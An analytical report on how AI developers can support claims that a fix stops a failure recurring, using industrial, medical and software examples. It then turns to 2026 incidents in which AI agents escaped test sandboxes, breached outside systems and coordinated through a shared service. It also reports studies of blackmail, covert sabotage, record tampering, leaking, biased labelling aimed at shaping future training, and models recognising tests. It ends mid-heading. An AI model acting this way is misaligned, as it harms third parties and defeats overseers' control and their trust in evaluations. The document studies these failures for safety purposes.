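*Established: the test environments had internet access that neither we nor our partner knew about. Sealing them would have prevented these intrusions. Observed: two of the three models mostly described the real systems as simulated. Not yet tested: whether that explains what they did. We will replay the transcripts with clearer signs that the systems are real. If the attacks continue, we will treat the models' behaviour as a second cause, and we will publish the result either way.*

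Anthropic would not have had to retract this wording in September. It commits the company in advance to a test that could prove it wrong, and it limits any early claim of non-recurrence to intrusions from environments that someone has confirmed are sealed. It would not have delayed the emergency response either. A pause works whatever the cause, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, a day before it identified the incidents.

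## Choosing a fix that can support the claim

Pausing cyber evaluations prevents further intrusions only during the pause. Anthropic was running its evaluations again by the end of August, so any assurance about further intrusions had to rest on what the company had changed in the meantime. Safety engineers in industry and medicine rank such changes by how well they tend to work, and a developer can use the ranking to judge roughly how strong a claim each change supports.

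### Ranking fixes by what they depend on

The *Hierarchy of Controls* from CDC, the American public health agency, ranks workplace safety measures in five levels. The first is elimination, such as changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical. The second is substituting something safer, and the third is engineering controls such as guards and ventilation. The fourth is administrative controls, which include training and limits on access, and the last is protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they work without much human action, while the other two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

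Hospitals use a version of this hierarchy written for mistakes. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ranks fixes that change the system above fixes that try to change people. The strong fixes include forcing functions (designs that make the wrong action impossible, like a plug that fits only one socket), automation and standardisation. The weak ones are checklists, rules and education.

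Decent evidence supports the general order. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. Training was ineffective without other measures. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, but the idea of a decision-to-use is helpful well beyond factories, because one can ask of any fix who has to choose correctly for it to work.

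The type of fix limits what a developer can claim. A patch to one faulty part shows little more than that this defect is gone. A barrier can support a claim about the route to the failure, provided that testers have looked for ways round it. Only removing the hazard comes close to supporting a claim about the harm itself, and that claim lapses if somebody brings the hazard back. An automatic check that must recognise danger, such as software that flags an unusual dose, will miss some cases, so its maker can claim only that the failure will happen less often, and ought to report how much the check misses. Rules, training and reminders can support the same claim for as long as people act on them, but they can't support a claim that the failure will never recur.

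Some researchers doubt that the ranking works in medicine. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 safety measures planned by teams in four British hospitals, and 35 fell into the weak administrative category. In their view, the ranking ignores how well a measure is carried out and whether it fits the hazard, so they did not conclude that the teams had chosen badly. They argue that where the problem is that staff do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than a new device. The rankings also differ. AHRQ's *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide*, from the American agency for healthcare quality, lists standardising a process among the stronger actions, whereas Liberati and colleagues had to classify standardised procedures as weak.

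It is also unclear how much hospitals gain by choosing fixes that rank higher. At the Toronto hospital group that Lan and colleagues studied, 16% of recommendations after critical incidents were aimed at the system, and a campaign raised the average to 30%. Preventable harm also fell, but the hospitals were making several other changes at the time and could not attribute the fall to this one. It seems best to treat the ranking as a default that good evidence about a particular fix can override.

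### Rules that held and rules that faded

The cancer drug vincristine should be injected into a vein. Injecting it into the fluid around the spine is almost always fatal, and the mistake is easy to make because some leukaemia patients also need other drugs injected there. In 2000 England's chief medical officer said the National Health Service (NHS) should reduce this error to zero. It happened again on 4 January 2001, when staff at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of 18-year-old Wayne Jowett, who died the following month. *Not again* (2001), an article in the British Medical Journal, appeared after this injection, less than a year after the chief medical officer set the goal. *Government to introduce safer administration of cancer drugs after fatal error* (Dyer, 2001) reports that the inquest heard similar errors had killed or paralysed 14 patients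 in 15 years.

The first response was mostly procedural. The *External inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre* (2001) recommended new practices and protocols for pharmacies and wards. Changes to the equipment came later. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust's *Record of receipt of documents about intrathecal chemotherapy*, a form that hospital staff sign, still lists a national alert of August 2008 on supplying vincristine in minibags. A minibag holds the drug diluted in perhaps 50 ml of fluid and is given through a drip, so unlike a syringe, it neither looks nor handles like a spinal injection. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, also points out that the warning label may not stay with the drug when it is transferred to a syringe.

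The NHS has since added a true forcing function. Staff must now prepare and give all spinal medicines with dedicated connectors, as the Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding risks with intrathecal administration* sets out. These connectors do not fit ordinary intravenous equipment, so a doctor who picks up the wrong drug at the bedside cannot attach it. This blocks the most obvious route to the error, but a pharmacist could still fill a spinal syringe with vincristine.

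In May 2012 the NHS's patient safety agency confirmed that it had received no reports of a fatal or serious case in the United Kingdom since Jowett's (Coombes, 2012, *Death of teenager from a drug error a decade ago*). At the earlier rate of nearly one a year, ten or eleven patients would have died or been paralysed in that time. More than seven of those years came before the minibag alert, when the protection consisted largely of protocols, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the ranking.

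Part of the explanation may be that some rules act as barriers. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities*, an American safety notice, recommends keeping vincristine out of areas where staff give spinal injections, and not dispensing it until any spinal injection is over. While staff follow those rules, vincristine is not in the room during a spinal injection. But the rules depend on people adopting them, and the same notice cites a survey that found "disturbingly low" use of both rules and of minibags, which safety bodies had been recommending for years. Noble and Donaldson, in *The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, say the error had gone unsolved worldwide for nearly 40 years. A recommended fix cannot support a claim that the error will not recur in hospitals that have not adopted it.

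Rules can also lose their effect over time, even where everyone has adopted them. On 12 December 1988, a commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction in south London, and 35 people died. A technician rewiring the signals had left an old wire loose and still connected at one end. The wire touched its former terminal, and a signal that should have turned red behind the stationary train did not. Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, found that nobody had made the independent count of wires that would have exposed the mistake. The railway then tightened its rules for installing and testing signal wiring and for checking that the people who did this work were competent.

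On 15 August 2017 a set of points sent a passenger train leaving London Waterloo the wrong way, into a stationary engineering train. The passenger train was moving slowly and nobody was hurt. During testing, staff had added wiring that was not in the approved design, and it hid that the points were in the wrong position. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch warned that the industry was forgetting the lessons of Clapham.

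The rules were still in force, but a wiring rule prevents nothing when an engineer under pressure ignores it. By contrast, the wrong syringe will not fit a spinal connector, even if the user has never heard of Wayne Jowett. Three decades without a comparable disaster probably made people less likely to follow the wiring rules, since fewer remembered what they were for. A developer whose claim depends on rules should therefore give the claim an expiry date or say who will check that people still follow the rules.

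### Cutting off the supply of new bugs

Google's Android operating system is the best-measured example of substitution. A memory-safety bug is a programming error that lets software read or write memory it should not access, and attackers prize such bugs. In C and C++, programmers must avoid these bugs themselves. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent most of them automatically, in Rust largely because the compiler rejects the faulty code.

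In 2019 memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, and the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. The share stayed above 70% through 2021, but Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) put it at 24% for 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that it had fallen below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell over the whole period, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of bug became more common. In 2023, however, the number rose slightly while the share went down.

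Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at that point. The change worked anyway because of how bugs age. If the density of vulnerabilities in new code is *d*₀ and their average lifetime is *λ* years, the density after *t* years is about

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(−*t*/*λ*).

If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer of them than new code. The longer lifetimes in another study give a factor of 3.4. Either way, vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code. Once programmers stop adding much unsafe code, the number of old bugs falls as people find and fix them. In Google's simulation, total vulnerabilities fell even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

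Google had spent years patching bugs after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them with automated tools. These other remedies dealt with bugs that programmers had already written and did not slow the arrival of new ones. They may still account for some of the improvement after 2019, since Google was also making its unsafe code safer during the same period.

Even this fix does not support a claim that the failure will never recur. Rust lets programmers suspend some of its checks inside marked blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and in 2025 the team found a memory-safety bug in one. The bug had not reached a public release, and on most devices a second layer of protection would have made it harmless by turning the faulty memory access into a crash. Vander Stoep uses that one bug in roughly 5 million lines to estimate a rate of 0.2 vulnerabilities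 per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One bug is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and people have had far longer to find faults in the older code, but the gap is so wide that there is little doubt the Rust code has the lower rate.

The claim also covers only the code that changed. A phone's modem runs its own software, written mostly in C and C++, and researchers have catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the type of modem that Google's Pixel phones use. According to Jacobs in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, patching those vulnerabilities did not change the underlying risk. Google has so far moved one exposed component of the modem to Rust.

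### The remedies of August 2026

A fix for an AI agent's failure may depend on a person acting correctly, on the model acting correctly, or on neither. The remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August 2026, after their models broke into outside systems, include all three kinds.

| Fix | How it can fail | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Someone leaves a connection open, or the model finds an unknown flaw | A route claim, for environments that someone has verified |
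| Classifier that blocks actions | A harmful action looks harmless, or the model learns to disguise it | A lower rate, with a stated miss rate |
| Monitoring with human response | A person dismisses the alert or acts too late | Shorter and smaller incidents |
| Instructions | The model ignores, reinterprets or loses sight of them | A lower rate in the setup tested |
| Further training | The new behaviour does not carry over to unfamiliar situations | A lower rate for that model |

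Isolation is the closest equivalent to the database separation that Replit introduced, but it had failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's models had an open connection, so they did not have to escape. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software, which could reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in that service and found another way out within days of OpenAI's first repair.

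OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a design meant to withstand such flaws. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and now has unreleased models try to break out, so that staff can fix any weaknesses the models find. It also asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which directly addresses its July failure.

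Anthropic's other main barrier is a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. When it detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It ranks high because it acts without waiting for anyone to make a decision. But it protects only against actions it recognises, and a model that loses reward during training whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

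A fix that relies on monitoring still depends on people to judge and act on the alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the shared service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The response failed even though the detection had worked. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem when reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

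OpenAI has since changed the default. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something, and for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than leaving the decision to judgement, although an agent could have close to an hour to act even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with that incident in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of intrusion.

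After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. According to the August documents, this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. If that holds up, it is a very large effect for a fix based on instructions, which the ranking would place near the bottom. It would also support Liberati and colleagues' view that a fix's fit can matter more than its category.

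Several things limit what a developer could claim from this finding. "Can drop" describes what is possible, perhaps the best case, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI credits the drop to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also gives no starting rate. If models had compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs, a hundredfold cut would leave 0.2%, or 20 cases in 10,000 runs. The finding also applies to a setup that the July evaluations deliberately left out, because they were meant to measure what the models could do with fewer restraints. It is therefore stronger evidence that customers were safer than that the next internal evaluation will be safer.

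Instructions can also lose their effect during a long task, as the scope reminder did in the Mythos 5 replays after a few more turns. Anthropic now asks evaluators to state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements about the environment, which may be false.

Further training is a deeper fix because the model carries the new behaviour into every setting. Anthropic has used it against blackmail, for example, and OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI's approach fits the cause well. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Developers still need to test whether a model trained to stop in such cases will also stop in situations unlike its training.

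Neither company promised that intrusions would not happen again. OpenAI says it aims to prevent similar incidents, but it describes the new architecture as a way "to reduce the likelihood" that one failure leads to unauthorised access. It warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, and Anthropic similarly warns that behaviours and causes may differ. Many of the measures were also unfinished in August, including OpenAI's tool for shutting down evaluations across the company. The companies' wording is weaker than Replit's "under any circumstance" and easier to defend. It is also harder to refute, because neither company said how often intrusions happened before the fixes or set a target for afterwards.

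### Whether barriers can keep pace

Marcus objects in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that nothing guarantees future models will not find new flaws and use them to break into systems, and he expects more such incidents. The July escapes partly support this, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Unlike a spinal connector, which only has to stop syringes that do not adapt, a barrier against models that keep getting better at finding flaws may hold today and fail next year even if nobody changes it.

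OpenAI's reply is that no single control has to stop every attempt, because an agent must defeat all the layers if they are independent. Suppose three independent layers each stop nine attempts in ten. An attempt then gets through all three one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with one time in ten for a single layer.

Multiplication also magnifies any weakening of the layers. If a more capable model gets past each layer half the time, five times as often as before, it gets past all three one time in eight, which is 125 times as often. Multiplying also assumes that the layers are independent, and real layers seldom fully are. If one administrator's password opens all three, the chance of an agent obtaining that password matters more than the product of the three probabilities.

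The agents could also work through the defences one at a time. They worked at OpenAI's systems for days and shared what they found, so each agent could use the others' successes. Under those conditions, a second layer mainly provides time for the breach of the first to trigger an alarm and for somebody to stop the run. The reply to Marcus therefore depends on the response to the alarm, which failed in June.

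Two other measures help barriers keep up with more capable models. Developers can continually attack the barriers with the newest models, as both companies say they are doing, so that the testers become more skilled as the contained agents do. They can also remove services from the sandbox, because a model cannot exploit a service that isn't there, however capable it is. Removal works for evaluations that need no outside connection, but much less well for agents that people buy to browse the web and change live systems.

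Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes OpenAI's spending on safeguards but does not see how the company can meet the challenges ahead while it treats them as a practical engineering problem. He may be right about much more capable systems, and August's fixes cannot settle whether he is. They could still justify a claim about the models that exist now, if the claim names those models and expires when a markedly stronger one arrives. The developer would then have to test its barriers again before running the new model, and might have to wait. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a temporary slowdown in scaling, and in late August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff checked the safeguards on smaller runs.

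## Testing the fix before announcing it

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before its agents broke out in July, so when a developer says it tested a fix, it matters how closely the test resembled what the fix would later face. The five kinds of test below are listed from easiest to hardest, and the harder ones support wider claims.

| Test | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original failure | The fix stops this event in these circumstances | The same failure with different details |
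| Change surface details such as names, wording and setting | The fix does not depend on those details | Other situations that set off the same mechanism |
| Use held-out cases with the same mechanism | The fix reaches cases that its designers did not train on or adjust it to | Mechanisms nobody thought to include |
| Let an independent team search for new routes to the harm | Skilled people with a stated amount of time and access found no route | Routes that take longer to find or exist only in real use |
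| Release to a limited group and watch | A failure rate in real use, for those users and that period | Rare failures, and users who behave differently |

Replaying the original failure is the minimum test of a fix, but a model that passes may still fail in a closely related incident. Anthropic replayed key moments from its July incidents with newer models, letting each model take a single turn. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always proceeded from the point where the research model had started on its target's neighbours.

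Surface details of a test can affect its result more than they should. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model sabotaged the research much less often when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name. A test that always used "Claude" would have made the model look safer than it was.

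A held-out test uses cases that the developer did not use to design or train the fix. The developer needs a diagnosis to choose cases with the same mechanism as the original failure, so a wrong diagnosis can spoil both the fix and the test.

A limited release can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. This happened at OpenAI when limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

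### The blackmail test and its proposed cause

The best-documented attempt to fix a model's behaviour and test the result began in 2025, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails revealed that another model would soon replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. In up to 96% of runs, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead with the replacement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the threat in 95% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, according to Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*.

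Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation and never blackmails. Kutasov and colleagues wrote the longer technical version.

They considered three possible causes. Training meant to make the model behave well might have rewarded the wrong things, or training for other skills might have had a bad side effect. The third possibility was a gap in safety training, which would leave the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail test made the model an agent that could send emails. They think the model had so little training for that role that it treated the prompt as the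 opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction.

The effect of the name fits this account, because a model playing "Claude" would stay closer to its trained character. An experiment in which the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs also fits. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The evidence against the other two causes is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence on whether training on coding or other skills had contributed. On X, Anthropic was more definite and called internet text that portrays AI as evil "the original cause".

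### Training towards the test and away from it

The researchers first tried training on near-copies of the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it unethically, such as by sabotaging a rival AI. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had declined to do so. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

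Next they kept the same kind of scenario and improved the answers. They generated the answers with added instructions to think carefully about ethics and act openly, then deleted those instructions before training. The model still declined in every answer, but it now tended to explain why. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

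The third dataset, "difficult advice", looked very different from the test. In it, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only gives advice, so it takes no actions and faces no dilemma of its own. This dataset did as well as the largest set of near-copies, though it had only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) compared with about 85 million. The quality of the answers was again decisive. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave.

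The researchers also ran a held-out check, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one model tries many ways of provoking another into misbehaving. Training on near-copies had lowered the blackmail score but did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice did best on the assessment's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

A test score is informative about behaviour elsewhere only while the tested cases are a fair sample of the rest, and training on near-copies ends that. If a share *w* of all relevant situations resembles the test, the overall rate of misbehaviour is

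*r* = *w* · *r*(test) + (1 − *w*) · *r*(rest).

Suppose the test score and the overall rate both start at 20% and *w* is 1%. Training that works only on situations like the test can cut the test score to zero while lowering the overall rate only to 19.8%. The model may have learned little more than to refuse when a shutdown notice appears next to a compromising secret. The advice data contain no such cue, so any improvement on the blackmail test has to come from something more general, perhaps the habit of reasoning about ethics. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies of the test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

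Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on near-copies of the blackmail test scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, was the only other released model that Anthropic trained on near-copies, so its score is not a held-out result. The scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are better evidence, but these models may have been trained on text about the scenario, which Anthropic published after Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished pretraining. The researchers also used these tests to compare many datasets, so the tests influenced the choice of fix even though they were kept out of training. The best result from many attempts is often partly luck. A developer can guard against this by keeping one last test unused until the fix is final.

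Kutasov and colleagues write that the zero reflects their current tests, "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale to more capable models. They also don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking. Anthropic adds that its auditing cannot yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Bölling nevertheless writes in a news report that the problem is "now considered solved", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

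### Looking for failures outside the test

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in models from six developers. The team included Anthropic staff and researchers from AISI and elsewhere, so it was only partly independent. They invented workplace scenarios and ran them with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor simulates the people and systems around the model. They read the transcripts, and when they found a clear failure, they usually ran the scenario 20 times with each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

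In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to an experiment on an AI model. It secretly replaced the experiment's key input with zeros and reported success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model interfered covertly, but several blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs.

In another scenario, a startup founder wanted to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in eight and Opus 4.8 in one.

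In a third, Opus 4.5 believed its company was publishing a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Opus 4.5 then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and drafted a question for her to post where other companies' researchers would see it. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count such coaching, so they counted direct leaks by the model instead. No model leaked directly in more than three of 20 runs.

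The fourth failure was the most common among Claude models, and the researchers studied it in a separate experiment with 90 calls per model and condition. They asked each model to label whether another model had obeyed its operator. The transcripts showed refusals to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so "non-compliant" was the correct label. The prompt said developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3%, which is strong evidence that the consequence was influencing its answers. When given an explicit option to decline, Claude models mostly took it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls.

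Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they had not found the version that would make that model fail. The samples are also small, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

These results are consistent with the narrow claim about blackmail. All the Claude models in the study came after Haiku 4.5, so by Anthropic's account they had perfect blackmail scores, and none of them blackmailed anyone in the study to avoid a shutdown. Lynch and colleagues also credit Anthropic with substantial progress on the original tests. But the results contradict a broader claim that Claude no longer works against its operators when it disagrees with them.

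The fix can fairly be tested against the broader claim too, because Kutasov and colleagues saw blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure and wanted to fix more than blackmail. But Lynch and colleagues did not test Opus 4 or any other Claude model from before the new training, so they cannot show whether the broader failure has become rarer. The automated assessment suggests that it has. Together, the two studies support the claim that the failure happens less often but rule out the claim that it no longer happens.

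Neither group tested whether the fix contributed to the mislabelling. The fix involved training models to reason about ethics, and the models that mislabelled transcripts often did so on ethical grounds. The connection is speculative, but a developer who trains a model to act on principle should probably test what it does when its principles conflict with its instructions.

### What a partial fall supports

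The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July led to a test, which the company described in September. The test was a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

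The drop from 82% to 33% removes about 60% of the failures in this test. That supports a claim that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than Mythos 5 to act harmfully in such an exercise, but not that the behaviour will never recur. At 33% per run, ten runs have about a 98% chance of including at least one severely harmful act. The drop also doesn't show which change helped, since the models differ in many ways.

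The improvement looks smaller next to the older models' results. Opus 4.6 acted harmfully in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7, one of the models that attacked a real company, did so in 22%. Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, and its successors are roughly back at the level of models that had already caused incidents. Anthropic doubts that the test can rank models precisely, and the rates are probably too high for all of them because the auditor tries to provoke harm. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of sandbox escapes, where the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

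Despite the lower rates, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model. It cited the recent incidents as the reason.

### When the model recognises the test

In every harmful run of the recreated exercise, the model had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic suspects that this belief makes harmful actions more likely, so these rates may overstate how often the models would harm systems they believed were real. In the blackmail test the effect is probably the opposite, since a model that recognises a test of its ethics has a reason to behave well. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can therefore raise or lower a score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that it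 has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Test awareness particularly weakens the evidence from the first perfect blackmail score. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* leaves out the full results for blackmail and two related scenarios because the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic said it did not trust the results as significant assurance of safety. The card also mentions "a handful of edge cases" of bad behaviour, so the perfect score reported later may cover a narrower set of tests.

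The same doubt applies to Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tested the model before its release, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a direct check in which researchers switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional" and reran the blackmail scenario. The blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, a figure that Lynch and colleagues also give. The 0% rate therefore depended partly on the model's suspicion, though the model still refused in about 93% of runs.

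Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal states into sentences. The company later used this tool on the Mythos 5 transcript. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the tool's output suggested 16% of the time that the model was aware of being tested, although the model never said so. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. Since the tool can be wrong, the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

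Some evidence points the other way. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing two models' awareness of being tested made neither more self-preserving. But in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, words suggesting awareness had appeared in only 0.8% of cases, so there was little to suppress. Increasing that model's awareness instead lowered its rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. The study is therefore much less reassuring about models that often notice tests than about models that rarely do.

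Running more tests does little to correct for evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Its measured failure rate will be 0.5%, and 100 runs will show no failures about 60% of the time. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 5%. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero however many tests the developer ran.

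Developers can instead make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all conventional tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, and later compared them with real use. Across several releases, including some it predicted only in retrospect, its median error was a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around tenfold. Registered predictions are a good model for claims about fixes, because the developer gives a rate in advance and real use can prove it wrong.

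However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and very few users give an assistant both a compromising secret and a reason to use it. To test for blackmail, a developer must therefore choose between an artificial scenario that the model may recognise as a test and a realistic one in which those conditions almost never occur.

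## How often fixes fail: measured rates from other fields

Some fixes fail even after careful testing. Before looking at the details of a particular claim, a reader can ask how often similar fixes have failed. Forecasters call this figure a base rate, and it provides a starting estimate that the details can raise or lower. Software engineers, weapons testers and hospitals have all kept relevant records, but they counted different things, and some of the most striking figures are not failure rates of fixes.

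### Patches that were wrong

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. The count includes fixes that introduced new errors, so the original bug did not come back in every case. Fixes for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were wrong most often, at 39%. These bugs come and go with small differences in timing, which makes it hard to confirm that a fix has worked. In that respect they resemble a language model's failures more than ordinary bugs do.

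Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, covered far more projects. They collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, using a national database as it stood in December 2016, and looked for vulnerabilities that had needed more than one fix. After setting aside those whose fixes all arrived within 24 hours, which were probably one fix split into parts, they had 440. They read 50 of these, chosen at random. In 26 the first fix had left the hole at least partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. The estimated share of incomplete fixes is therefore

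(440 / 3,094) × (26 / 50) ≈ 7%,

and the same calculation gives about 5% for fixes that introduced new errors. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone could put the 7% anywhere from about 5% to 9%.

Both percentages are probably too low. Li and Paxson could find a second fix only if its description mentioned the vulnerability or the first fix, and the newest patches had not had much time to fail. Half of the incomplete fixes they read took about six months or longer to correct.

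Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, report that 12% of security fixes are incomplete. They appear to have added Li and Paxson's 7% and 5%, which counts the overlapping cases twice. Allowing for the overlap, about 11% of fixes had at least one of the two problems. Liu and colleagues' own collection of 26 faulty Linux kernel fixes gives no rate, because they searched for fixes already known to be faulty, but it shows how fixes go wrong. Some developers mistook a crash's symptom for its cause. Others understood the cause but missed the same fault elsewhere. For example, one fix covered several file systems but left one out. Another developer reset the wrong variable, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues also searched the kernel for code resembling faults already fixed, and found two more incomplete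 fixes that nobody had reported.

### Exploited flaws that resembled old ones

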